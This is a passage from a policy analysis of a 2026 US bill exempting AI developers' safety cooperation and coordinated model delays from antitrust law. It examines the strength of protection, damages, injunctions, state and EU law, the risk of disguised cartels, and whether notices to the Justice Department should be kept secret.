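Unlike the bill, this procedure would give officials some control over when companies release models, and a developer might agree to an unrelated demand to get approval. Limiting officials' conditions to the named danger and its effect on competition would reduce that risk. Congress might still prefer the bill's notice for very short delays, perhaps two weeks or less, where the possible harm to customers is small and even a quick review would take up most of the delay.

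## How strong the protection should be

The strength of the protection determines what a plaintiff can still do to developers after they receive it through the review procedure. Statutes vary widely, and some can stop a lawsuit at the start while others only reduce what a winning plaintiff collects.

The difference matters at three stages of a case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. If the suit goes forward, the companies have to hand over documents and let their executives testify, which is often the most expensive part. A trial then decides the disputed facts. Many cases settle before trial, for an amount that reflects the likely judgment and the cost of continuing.

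### Six forms of protection

| Form | Motion to dismiss | Trial | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The judge dismisses the suit if the conduct clearly qualifies | Rarely reached | The defendant has little reason to pay |
| Exemption as an affirmative defense | Seldom helps, because the defense depends on facts outside the complaint | The defendant wins if it proves the defense | The plaintiff can demand money for the cost and risk of a trial |
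| Presumption of legality | The plaintiff must allege facts that could rebut the presumption | The plaintiff must rebut it with evidence | Weak claims lose most of their value |
| Guaranteed rule of reason | The plaintiff must allege harm to competition in a particular market | The plaintiff must prove that harm, and the defendant may answer with benefits to competition | The price falls because the plaintiff's case is costlier and less certain |
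| Detrebling | No change | The same side wins, but the award is the actual loss | The price falls by up to two-thirds |
| Fee-shifting | May discourage a baseless suit | The losing plaintiff may have to pay the defendant's lawyers | Only very weak claims become cheaper |

Full immunity works best when a judge can recognize the protected conduct from the complaint. In 2002, a group of doctors sued over the program that matches medical graduates with hospital training posts, alleging that it held down their pay. Part of the suit survived a motion to dismiss. In April 2004 Congress passed a provision, "Confirmation of antitrust status of graduate medical resident matching programs" (U.S. Code, 2017), that declared participation in the program lawful and barred plaintiffs from using that participation as evidence of an antitrust violation. The court dismissed the case within months. The protection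 was complete but narrow, because it did not cover hospitals that agreed with one another on pay.

The 2015 cybersecurity act's rule of prompt dismissal should similarly work because a judge can usually tell whether a message described a computer attack. A judge would find it much harder to tell from a complaint why several companies postponed their models, so a statute that grants "immunity" but makes it depend on motive would not secure early dismissal.

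A presumption of legality puts the burden on the plaintiff. ITIF, a technology policy institute, proposes one in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) for exchanges of information that is "not strategic, sufficiently historical, and appropriately aggregated". These criteria suit data on prices or wages but would exclude most AI safety warnings, which are recent and concern one company's model. An AI statute would need other conditions, such as requiring the message to be technical and contain no release dates. ITIF also addressed its proposal to the agencies, and a presumption in their guidelines would not bind a court.

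A guaranteed rule of reason would protect joint testing well, because a customer would struggle to prove that the tests harmed competition. It would protect coordinated delay less. Holland & Knight calls the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason "outcome-determinative" for agreements to slow development. The per se rule would decide the case against the developers, but they can still lose under the rule of reason, because customers can point to a product they did not get and the developers cannot cite safety as a benefit. For the rule of reason to protect a delay, Congress would have to add risk reduction to the benefits a court may weigh.

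The joint research act combines detrebling and fee-shifting. These make it less expensive to misjudge whether an agreement is legal, but they don't change which agreements are legal.

### Damages when several companies are liable

Joint and several liability adds to the danger of treble damages for defendants in an antitrust conspiracy, because the plaintiff can collect the whole judgment from any one of them, whatever that company's share of the sales. In many other kinds of case, a defendant that has paid more than its share can recover part of the money from the others, a right called contribution. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law provides no such right.

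Suppose a large developer and a small one agree to delay their models. A court finds the agreement illegal, and business customers prove a loss of $100 million. The large developer made 90 percent of the affected sales and the small one 10 percent. The figures below leave out interest and legal fees.

| | Trebling | Detrebling | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total judgment | $300 million | $100 million | $0 |
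| Large developer's share by sales | $270 million | $90 million | $0 |
| Small developer's share by sales | $30 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Most that either developer might have to pay | $300 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Small developer's bill if the large one first settles for a fifth of the judgment | $240 million | $80 million | $0 |

The last row shows why defendants hurry to settle. Courts treble the loss first and then subtract what other defendants have paid, so a cheap settlement for one company leaves the rest with a larger bill. Here the large developer settles for $60 million, and the small one owes eight times its share by sales. Even if the small developer has a 90 percent chance of winning at trial, it may still feel pressure to settle, because it faces a 10 percent chance of a judgment that could bankrupt it.

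Detrebling alone does not solve this problem, because the small developer could still owe $80 million for $10 million of harm. A better model is the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004, under which a company that reports its own cartel and helps the victims sue owes only the actual loss on its own sales. If an AI statute used the same rule, the small developer would owe $10 million. Customers would then bear the loss if a developer could not pay its share, although this matters less when the largest defendant is the size of Google.

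There is also a principled argument for detrebling. One reason for trebling damages is that many cartels are never caught, so those that are caught have to pay enough to deter the rest. That reason is weaker for developers that report their agreement to the Department of Justice beforehand, because they have not hidden it from the government. The argument does not extend to developers whose notice was false or incomplete.

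### The affirmative defense in the 2026 bill

Senator Schiff's office describes the bill's protection as a "targeted affirmative defense". Under the U.S. Senate text, each company must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. The exemption for coordinated delay does not mention good faith, but the clause on the defense still requires companies to prove it.

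The bill does not specify who must prove the other conditions, such as timely notice or reasonable internal controls. A defendant normally has to prove every element of an affirmative defense, so a careful company would collect evidence on each condition.

A plaintiff does not have to anticipate the defense in its complaint, and a judge can dismiss a suit because of the defense only if the complaint itself establishes that it applies. Suppose customers allege that three developers held back their new models to protect sales of the old ones, and the developers reply that they did so because a test had revealed a danger. When deciding whether to dismiss the suit, the judge has to accept the customers' account of the motive, so the suit continues and the customers' lawyers search the executives' messages for any mention of revenue or rivals. The judge could still end the case before trial if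 the evidence left no real dispute about the facts, but judges are often reluctant to do that when the outcome depends on motive.

This weakness matters little for a call between two researchers about a software flaw. A technical warning seldom reduces competition, so a suit over it would probably fail before the court considered the defense. The weakness matters more for a coordinated delay, which is the kind of agreement that most needs the bill's protection and gets it most slowly. The written agreement may be all the plaintiff needs to allege a per se violation, and the companies would then have only the defense to rely on.

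Cautious lawyers would probably find the bill sufficient for most exchanges of technical information, because they could cite a statute and tell researchers what to record. For a coordinated delay, they would advise that the company would probably win in court, but perhaps only after years of litigation, and that it would owe treble damages if a jury doubted its motives. A company that feared a catastrophe might accept that risk, but a startup might not, because losing one case could put it out of business.

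The burden of proof also has a good reason behind it. Developers know why they made an agreement, and a customer can only guess. Just Security counts the burden among the safeguards against abuse, and removing it would make the exemption much easier for a cartel to use. A drafter could keep it and still shorten the litigation or limit the damage:

- A company that filed its test results and a planned end date before the delay could enjoy a presumption of good faith, which a plaintiff would have to challenge with specific facts.
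- The court could postpone discovery until it had ruled on the motion to dismiss, as Congress required for securities suits in 1995, and then take evidence on purpose before anything else.
- A company that gave proper notice and acted in good faith, but failed to prove its exclusive purpose, could owe only the actual loss on its own sales. The bill has nothing between complete exemption and treble damages.
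- If an official had examined and approved the delay, the companies could have immunity from damages for the approved period, provided that they had told the truth.

The last of these would give developers the most certainty, and the government would test their claim before customers lost the right to sue.

### Injunctions under the bill and its predecessors

An injunction orders companies to stop a practice but does not make them pay for past harm. A statute can therefore protect developers from damages while letting the government end an agreement that has become harmful. In 1984, Congress similarly barred antitrust damages against cities and counties but left injunctions available.

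The Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft followed this approach. Its injunction clause, which Felstead quotes, covered anticompetitive conduct that "but for" the exemption "would have violated antitrust laws". Harm to competition would have been enough for an injunction, even if the developers had good motives. The two later texts took different approaches.

| Text | What the government must establish | Who decides | What the companies lose |
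|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft | Anticompetitive conduct that would be illegal without the exemption | A court | The right to continue |
| June 2026 amendment | Bad faith, or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | The Attorney General or the FTC, before a court considers an injunction | The exemption itself |
| 2026 bill, if the companies prove their defense | A likely overall increase in covered AI security risks | A court | Protection from the injunction |

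Under the bill, the Attorney General can seek an injunction only against a violation, but conduct that meets the exemption is not a violation, so the clause on increased risk would never apply if read literally. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, so a judge would probably ask whether the conduct would be illegal without the exemption and then consider the risk. Schnabel and Crane describe the clause the same way.

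On that reading, an injunction requires harm to competition, but such harm appears not to be enough. Suppose developers honestly agree to a one-year delay that slightly reduces the chance of a biological attack and costs hospitals and businesses billions of dollars. Once the developers have proved their purpose, the Attorney General cannot stop the delay by pointing to the cost or by showing that three months would have achieved nearly as much. The extra nine months might be evidence that their purpose was not exclusive, but an honest mistake about the time needed would not be.

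The same clause could also be too strong under an administration that dislikes pauses. Holland & Knight notes the tension between slowing down and keeping the American lead over China. The bill's list of risks includes China developing AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. The Attorney General could argue that almost any American delay increases that risk by giving Chinese developers time to catch up. A judge would then have to compare that risk with the one the delay was meant to reduce.

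If the companies lost under this clause, they would lose only their immunity from an injunction, so customers still could not claim damages for an honest agreement that later proved unwise. The clause also applies only to suits by the Attorney General, so a state or customer seeking an injunction could not defeat a proven defense by showing that the delay had made AI more dangerous.

The House Rules Committee text of June was much riskier for developers. An agency's determination would have removed the exemption for all purposes, not only for injunctions, so a customer could have used that determination to claim treble damages. The amendment set no standard of evidence for the agency and did not provide for a hearing. Lawyers could hardly have told developers that an agreement was safe when an official could remove its protection by letter.

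The July text fixed this by moving the decision to a court, but it also dropped the government's power to act solely to protect competition. A compromise would let a court end a delay if the Attorney General showed either that the delay increased the covered risks or that a shorter or narrower delay would reduce those risks about as well. The companies would owe no damages for the time before the order. Judges would find the second claim easier to assess, since they would be comparing two versions of the same agreement.

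### State law

State claims can increase the damages a defendant owes. Under federal antitrust law, generally only direct purchasers can recover damages, but many states also let indirect purchasers sue. A hospital that uses a model through another company's software might therefore have a claim for damages under state law but not federal law.

The 2026 bill borrows a definition from the U.S. Code that covers state antitrust laws only so far as they are "consistent with" the federal ones. A court could find that a stricter state law is inconsistent with federal law, in which case the exemption would not protect developers from the law that put them at most risk.

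The sponsors seem to have noticed, because the bill adds a sentence, absent from the June amendment, that treats these laws as consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". A company can usually obey a strict state law and a milder federal one at the same time, so most state antitrust laws should count as consistent. But the bill does not specify what the state laws must not conflict with. If the comparison is with the bill itself, a state law written to forbid coordinated AI delays might fall outside the exemption, and developers would have to argue that federal law overrides it under the Constitution.

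A simpler federal definition, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, covers "the antitrust laws of any State or subdivision thereof", with no test of consistency. A drafter could use those words and add that the exemption overrides contrary state law. The drafter should also mention state unfair competition statutes, because a plaintiff could argue that they are not antitrust laws.

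### The FTC Act, criminal law and other claims

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair methods of competition and, separately, unfair or deceptive practices. The bill's definition covers only unfair methods of competition, so the FTC could still pursue developers for deception if they publicly blamed a delay on a danger that their own tests had ruled out. Drafters should leave this gap in the protection because it poses little risk to honest companies.

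The exemption also appears to cover criminal charges, although the bill doesn't mention them. Exempt conduct does not violate any antitrust law, and the definition in Counsel Stack's *Definitions; short title* includes the Sherman Act of 1890 among those laws. This protection may matter more to executives than protection from damages, because an individual convicted under section 1 of the Sherman Act faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to CustomsMobile.

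The bill applies its burden of proof to "any action or proceeding" under the antitrust laws, so an executive facing prosecution might have to prove the purpose of the agreement. Prosecution is unlikely for a delay that the companies reported in advance, but a drafter could easily remove the doubt. The energy research statute in OpenJurist's *42 USC 5909* denies both immunity from "civil or criminal liability" and defenses to antitrust actions, and it names them separately. An AI statute could be just as specific in ruling out prosecution for conduct that the companies had accurately described in their notice.

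The safe harbor would not block claims outside antitrust law. Holland & Knight's list of other legal risks includes trade secrets, export controls, directors' duties to shareholders and state laws on advanced AI. A customer whose contract promised a new model by March could also sue for breach of contract. Congress could override such contracts, but developers can avoid the problem in most of them by reserving the right to postpone a release for safety reasons.

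### Foreign competition law

No American statute can change another country's competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU, including those that limit production or "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $5 billion, far more than the judgment in the example above.

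American permission would be a poor defense in Europe. In a 1988 case before the European Court of Justice, wood pulp producers, some of them members of an American export association, argued that American law allowed their cooperation. The court answered that the Webb-Pomerene Act exempted export cartels from American antitrust law but did not require anyone to form one, so the producers could have obeyed both legal systems. The 2026 bill also permits agreements without requiring them. A federal order to stop would give developers a better argument, because they would be legally required to obey it.

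Developers could argue that an agreement to delay a model qualifies for the EU's exemption for beneficial agreements because the delay makes the model safer. The exemption requires technical or economic progress and a fair share of the gain for consumers. Developers could also exclude Europe from the delay, but a model that is dangerous in the United States would be dangerous there too.

Congress could help by letting the Antitrust Division explain the danger to foreign authorities before a delay begins, if the companies ask it to. The bill currently prevents this because it allows the Department to use the companies' notice only when deciding whether to seek an injunction.

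## Preventing cartels that use safety as a cover

The more strongly a statute protects safety agreements, the more a cartel would gain by posing as one. Several officials and competitors expect an exemption for AI developers to create this incentive.

### The objection

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said at Georgetown University on 15 September 2026 that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. According to The Indian Express, he thought such companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but Amodei had just asked for both regulation and an exemption.

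This warning is economically sound. Competition from outsiders tends to break up cartels, as it did with price-fixing export associations. If every new AI developer first had to pass expensive audits, fewer would enter the market and a cartel could last longer. Regulation and an exemption could therefore do more harm together than either would alone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, was blunter. In a post of 13 September, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and can slow down whenever they like. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," he told them, in a passage that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He also questioned whether their motives were purely altruistic. Some caution is in a company's commercial interest, because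 it may have to pay for the harm if its model enables a damaging cyberattack, and customers already prefer predictable models.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* compares Amodei's plan to two earlier cases. In 1975, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission approved three firms to rate bonds for its capital rules but never published criteria for approving others. Gomez writes that there were still only three 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to risky mortgage securities. In 1985, European carmakers obtained an antitrust exemption by arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and repair. As a smaller competitor of the companies Gomez criticizes, Cohere has an interest in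 the argument, but he is also well placed to notice if they shut others out.

The objection is serious even if the developers sincerely fear their own models. They hold most of the evidence about the danger, and a company can believe that a rival's release is unsafe and still profit from the delay. Some of them also have financial ties. According to aicentral, Microsoft sells its own AI products and owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

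Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who wants AI companies to be liable for harm their agents cause, answered the request for an exemption with "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

### The supporters' reply

Schnabel and Crane, who advised the bill's sponsors, argue in Just Security that its burden of proof, internal controls, notice requirement and injunctions make abuse "highly unlikely". They add that small developers would benefit too, since these developers currently have even fewer ways to cooperate on security than large ones.

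The bill also contains no licensing or audit requirement. The combination that alarms Ferguson would arise only if Congress passed such rules as well.

Sacks's advice to "just do it" overlooks the disadvantage of acting alone. Roger Alford, the former Antitrust Division official, told Clubic that the developers want an exemption because they do not want to slow down while their rivals continue at full speed. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". But section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a plaintiff to prove an agreement, so agreeing would give plaintiffs that element of their case. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public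 statements, including Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The suit may well fail, because chief executives who publicly favor the same policy have not necessarily made an agreement.

The supporters are right that a crude cartel would have trouble proving that safety was its only purpose, but "highly unlikely" is too confident. Most of their safeguards work only after someone is suspicious enough to sue, and none determines who may join an agreement.

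### Four abuses and their warning signs

Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center proposes judging a collaboration by whether it is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation. An AI safety agreement could do any of these, and each leaves different evidence.

A pause can hold back one developer while another catches up. The warning sign is that the pause doesn't match the safety work, for example if the end date moves to suit the slower company's release or the parties transfer engineers from safety to new products. A leader can also use a pause to strengthen its position. It might agree to stop training new models but continue to use its best model internally to write code and plan successors. Rivals with weaker models would fall further behind, even though everyone was obeying the same rule. A reviewer should therefore ask which activities the agreement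 leaves unrestricted and which companies are best at them.

Companies can exclude entrants most easily through a shared standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a private fire-safety code that many governments adopted as law. A manufacturer wanted the code to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the organization that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused to shield Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, from antitrust liability. There was a scientific reason to worry that plastic pipe might give off toxic fumes in a fire, but the steel companies won by packing the meeting. In AI, one sign of similar abuse would be a threshold or a refusal of membership that the group could not justify by pointing to a danger.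 Another would be a test that outsiders cannot run because the members keep the data.

Commercial information is hard to keep out of safety exchanges. For example, the computing records that developers might compare to verify a pause could reveal what it costs them to train and run a model. The best clues that an exchange is cover for a cartel are who takes part and how detailed the information is. Companies sharing security information don't need sales staff in the discussion, and they can usually do without forecasts for individual products. If competitors change their prices or release dates soon after a meeting, an investigator should find out what they discussed.

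Developers could also agree not to adopt better safeguards, which Alford calls quality manipulation. Customers would probably never notice, because the price stays the same and no product disappears. The evidence would be inside the companies, showing that one or more members had planned a stronger safeguard, knew how to build it, and dropped it after talking to the others.

### The car emissions case

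The European Commission punished this kind of agreement in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had developed systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A car that uses more AdBlue can remove more of the harmful nitrogen oxides, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

The companies' engineers met regularly to discuss the technology. According to the Commission, they agreed from 2009 to 2014 on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared information about how much liquid their cars would use. Each company could then be confident that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

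| Company | Fine |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen group | About €502 million |
| BMW | About €373 million |
| Daimler | None, because it reported the cartel. It would otherwise have owed about €727 million |

The companies had not fixed prices or divided customers. The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before found a cartel based only on limits to technical development.

The Commission did accept the engineers' work on a standard opening for the tank and on quality standards for the liquid. A drafter should not expect abusive and useful cooperation to take place in separate meetings, since the same engineers may discuss both. Among AI developers, an agreement on how to measure a monitoring system's accuracy would resemble the standard opening, while an agreement to cap the computing power each developer uses for monitoring would resemble the limit on tank size.

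In 1969, the Department of Justice made a similar accusation when it sued the major American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back smog-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation.

### Open membership and dangerous information

The most direct protection against exclusion is a rule that lets any qualified developer join. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court found that a news agency had broken antitrust law through bylaws that let member newspapers block their competitors from joining. The agency could set conditions for membership, but it could not penalize applicants for competing with members. An AI statute could require written criteria, reasons for any refusal and an appeal to someone outside the group.

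Openness is risky when the information is dangerous. If a model has helped a tester design a pathogen, each new member that receives the details could leak them. Members may also decide not to share important information if they have to share it with the whole group.

The statute can avoid much of this conflict by distinguishing conclusions from hazardous details. Any developer can safely learn that models above a certain level have begun to help with pathogen design, how serious the problem is, and which kinds of safeguard work. Very few people need to see the tester's exchange with the model. A neutral laboratory, perhaps the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could keep the sensitive questions and run them on any developer's model, so a startup would get its results without possessing the questions.

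How long information stays restricted should also depend on whether the danger can be fixed. A prompt that defeats several models' safeguards should go first to the companies that can fix those safeguards, including any outside the group, and be shared more widely once they have done so. A method for making a pathogen will still be dangerous months later, so the restriction on it may have to be permanent.

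The small group that receives details could require applicants to have secure storage, vetted staff and a model capable enough to pose the same problem. Even these criteria can exclude a rival, because a startup may be unable to afford protection against a foreign intelligence service. Letting startups read the material at the neutral laboratory would avoid most of that expense. The group should also judge applicants by how they handle secrets, not by whether they publish their model weights, because open-weight developers are some of its members' most important competitors.

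Joint decisions about who may use an unreleased model need outside supervision as well as neutral criteria, because the model is a valuable product. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, wants regulators to oversee Anthropic's Project Glasswing to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel.

### Other safeguards and their costs

Internal controls keep information shared for safety away from employees who could use it commercially. A large developer can have its security team receive a rival's warning, record who reads it and withhold it from staff who set prices or plan products. This separation is harder at a ten-person startup, where everyone does several jobs. It can also delay repairs, since the engineers who understand a model's flaws often build its next version. The statute should therefore forbid commercial use of the information and let the required controls vary with a company's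 size.

An independent intermediary can keep competitors from seeing one another's plans. It would collect test results and proposed release dates, then tell the group only whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. But an intermediary can become the center of a cartel. In 2024, the Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents.

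The choice of intermediary is also contentious. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as one of the organizations that could place evaluators inside AI companies. Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, adds that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a startup can. These objections are reasons to make independent evaluators disclose their financial ties and charge small developers less, but not to rule them out. Gomez's history of the rating firms is also a reason to publish criteria by which new evaluators can qualify.

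Officials can attend the meetings where companies negotiate safety agreements. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a government official chairs the meetings at which companies draw up voluntary agreements, and representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend. Amodei has said it would help for the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". This remark is weak evidence for the cartel charge, although Townhall treats it as the best evidence. Companies planning a secret cartel would be unlikely to invite the government, and inviting it is a sensible precaution for companies that fear a lawsuit.

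A sympathetic official who attends the companies' meetings can still protect them from new competitors. Townhall notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years. Having an official present also slows urgent exchanges and may make engineers less candid, so a statute should require it for negotiations over a delay but not for calls about a software flaw.

Minutes are cheaper and give investigators a record to check. At a discussion covered by PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, one speaker advised companies to link each restriction to the collaboration's purpose and review it regularly. He warned about restrictions that were defensible at first but "became stale over time". A delay could easily become unjustified if the developers fixed the danger in a month but kept the delay in place. Lawyers may edit minutes until they contain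 little of use, or the minutes may record hazardous details. Requiring the date, participants, subjects and decisions, with technical details in a secure annex, would limit both problems.

A least-restrictive-means test would protect a restriction only if no milder one could reduce the danger as much. Developers who agreed to halt training for six months would have to explain why they could not have halted it for three, or kept training and delayed only the release. This test is the best safeguard against a pause that suits a competitor's schedule. But a plaintiff with two years to prepare can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure. A court should therefore ask whether the restriction was reasonably necessary on the evidence available at the time, and consider only alternatives that the developers could have verified.

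A company that breaks the safe harbor's conditions should lose its protection, as should any company that knowingly helped it. Other members should keep theirs, because careful companies would not join if one employee's mistake could expose every member to treble damages. Minor errors should carry no penalty if the company reports and corrects them promptly.

### What the 2026 bill includes

| Safeguard | Requirement in the 2026 bill |
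|---|---|
| Open membership | None |
| Internal controls | Companies that receive information or assistance must have "reasonable" controls |
| Independent intermediary | None |
| Officials or monitors at meetings | None |
| Minutes | None |
| Least-restrictive-means test | None |
| Loss of protection for breach | A recipient loses the exemption if it misuses what it received or lacks reasonable controls |

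The U.S. Senate text is strongest on internal controls, although they need only "limit the extent" of other uses. Its penalty may be too broad, because a recipient that fails to comply loses the entire exemption, including, on a literal reading, its protection for a coordinated delay. A developer that mishandled one technical warning could therefore face damages over an unrelated delay. The bill should withdraw protection only for the exchange or agreement connected with the breach.

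The lack of a membership rule is a more serious weakness. Any two companies can qualify, so startups can form their own groups, but they have no right to join one formed by the leading developers. The top two developers could share test data only with each other. A rejected startup could point out that the bill does not permit boycotts in the exchange of information, but it would have to persuade a court that its exclusion was a boycott.

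The bill's list of forbidden conduct has a larger gap. Its clearest prohibitions, the bans on price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and other cartel conduct, limit only the clause on sharing information and assistance, not the clause on delay, which covers the riskier activity.

Suppose one developer agrees not to release models for drug research and another agrees not to release models for software security, because each considers the other's safeguards better in the field it gives up. They have divided two markets between them. The information clause could not protect this agreement, but the delay clause covers agreements "otherwise limiting" the release of AI. The developers' lawyers would argue that Congress deliberately left the prohibition out of that clause, and might defend a minimum price as a way of limiting a model's use. The developers would still have to prove that reducing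 a covered risk was their exclusive purpose, and the minimum price would probably fail that test. The division of markets would be a closer case, and a court should not have to decide it by examining the developers' motives.

The drafters probably left the list of prohibitions out of this clause because a coordinated delay is itself a joint refusal to supply a product, so a ban on boycotts could cancel the protection the clause is meant to give. The bill could avoid this problem and still apply every prohibition to both clauses by stating that a temporary limit on the parties' own models is not, by itself, a boycott or a market allocation. Developers could then delay their models together but could not punish a company that refused to join. They would also lose any protection for jointly blocking suspected distillers.

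The list should also mention pay and hiring. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) quotes Abbott's view that any safe harbor should exclude agreements on wages, prices, output and customers. AI developers compete intensely for researchers and might present an agreement not to recruit one another's staff as a way to protect secrets. If Congress followed Abbott's list exactly, however, the exclusion for output agreements would also keep coordinated delay out of the safe harbor.

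Neither the list nor the delay clause deals expressly with an agreement like the carmakers'. A promise not to improve a safeguard does not normally limit the release or use of AI, so the delay clause should not protect it. But that clause covers limits on "testing, or evaluation", and developers could claim that a joint cap on testing reduced the risk of an accident during tests. Some dangerous tests may justify such a cap, but the bill should allow it only for the named test and leave developers free to exceed any common safeguard.

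## Publishing the agreements or keeping them confidential

Most safeguards against a disguised cartel work only if someone outside the group knows that an agreement exists. Under the 2026 bill, developers that coordinate a delay must notify the Department of Justice, which must keep the notice from the public.

### What publication makes possible

Without a published notice, customers cannot tell whether a developer released a model late because of technical trouble or because it agreed with a rival to wait. If they knew about the agreement, they could sue or ask the developers for early access. A smaller developer could ask to join the agreement or object that it shuts out competitors. State attorneys general could open their own investigations, and researchers could check whether the claimed danger also exists in models that anyone can already use.

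Publication also makes a false explanation riskier. Suppose two companies say they are holding back their models for safety tests, when the real reason is that one of them isn't ready. Employees who know the real reason would see the public explanation and could contradict it. The FTC could also treat a false public notice as deception, whereas a false notice that only the Department reads does not mislead customers.

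Outsiders learn about cooperation mainly when the companies choose to mention it. OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks before its policy chief described the talks at a briefing in Washington, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Felstead found very few public details about how the Frontier Model Forum's members share information. The consumers who sued four developers in September relied on public statements, so companies that say less are harder to sue.

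Even outsiders with an official role can lack information. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* quotes a panelist, Frazier, who called the missing public record "the larger problem". He said the unpaid auditors who reviewed the attack on Hugging Face could not see some files and left basic questions unanswered. A public notice would help auditors know what to request, though it would not give them those files.

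### What a notice can give away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the types he described apply to a notice of a coordinated delay:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the steps by which a model helped a tester grow a pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general approach, even without the details. A notice could reveal that models are most helpful at one particular stage of making a weapon.
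- An attention hazard comes from pointing people toward something they could have found already but had overlooked.

The 2026 bill makes these hazards more likely because it requires a notice to detail the "specific" risk. If the risk is a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several models, publishing the notice before the developers have fixed those safeguards would give attackers the prompt.

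A notice can also expose commercial information. If two companies agree to wait until September to release their models, and one is known to be ready, readers could infer that the other is behind. Investors and potential recruits would notice, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which company's model was worth stealing. Developers outside the agreement could time their releases to fill the gap, or they could slow down too, which would spread the loss of competition beyond the companies that signed.

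Finally, publication makes lawsuits more likely, because a notice is evidence of an agreement. Companies that fear this might prefer an informal understanding that leaves no record. Congress can make that less tempting by rewarding publication, as it did in the joint research act, which limits the damages that ventures owe if they let the government publish their names. The 2026 bill offers a full exemption, which is worth more than limited damages, without requiring publication.

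### The secrecy rule in the 2026 bill

The U.S. Senate text protects what developers submit about a coordinated delay and any information derived from it that would reveal its substance. The government may use this material only for the purposes of the section on injunctions. The material is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and the Department must withhold it "without discretion".

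The Freedom of Information Act already protects classified information, trade secrets and confidential business information. Officials generally have to release the rest of a document if they can separate it from the protected parts. The bill replaces this approach with a complete ban on disclosure by officials, who could not release even a short summary they considered harmless. Developers may still publish their own notices.

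Much of this wording comes from the 2015 cybersecurity act, which treats cyber threat indicators the same way. Secrecy is easier to justify for those technical warnings than for agreements that keep products from customers, as in the 2026 bill. The 2026 bill also allows agencies only one use of the information they receive, whereas the 2015 act allows several, including preventing a specific threat of death or serious injury.

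Supporters have said little about keeping the notices secret. Senator Schiff's office presents advance notice as a safeguard, and Just Security counts it among the bill's protections against abuse, but neither mentions that the notices stay secret. Schiff's office also says companies must give notice before "any coordinated action", although the bill requires it only for delays.

| Who might want the notice | Likely position under the 2026 bill |
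|---|---|
| FTC | Has no right to a copy, though the Antitrust Division could perhaps consult it about an injunction |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Could perhaps advise the Division on an injunction, but could not use the notice to warn other developers |
| Congress | Could demand a copy, but the Department might cite the limit on use |
| State attorneys general | Get nothing from the Department, but could demand documents from the companies |
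| Private plaintiffs | Could get it from the companies, usually only after a suit survives a motion to dismiss |
| Excluded developers and the public | Get nothing unless a company, a leak or a court filing reveals it |

The June 2026 amendment, whose House Rules Committee text had a nearly identical secrecy rule, would have sent every notice to the FTC as well. The FTC would be a useful second reader because its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is skeptical of an exemption. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert who favored business review letters wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better", which is a reason not to rely on one agency alone.

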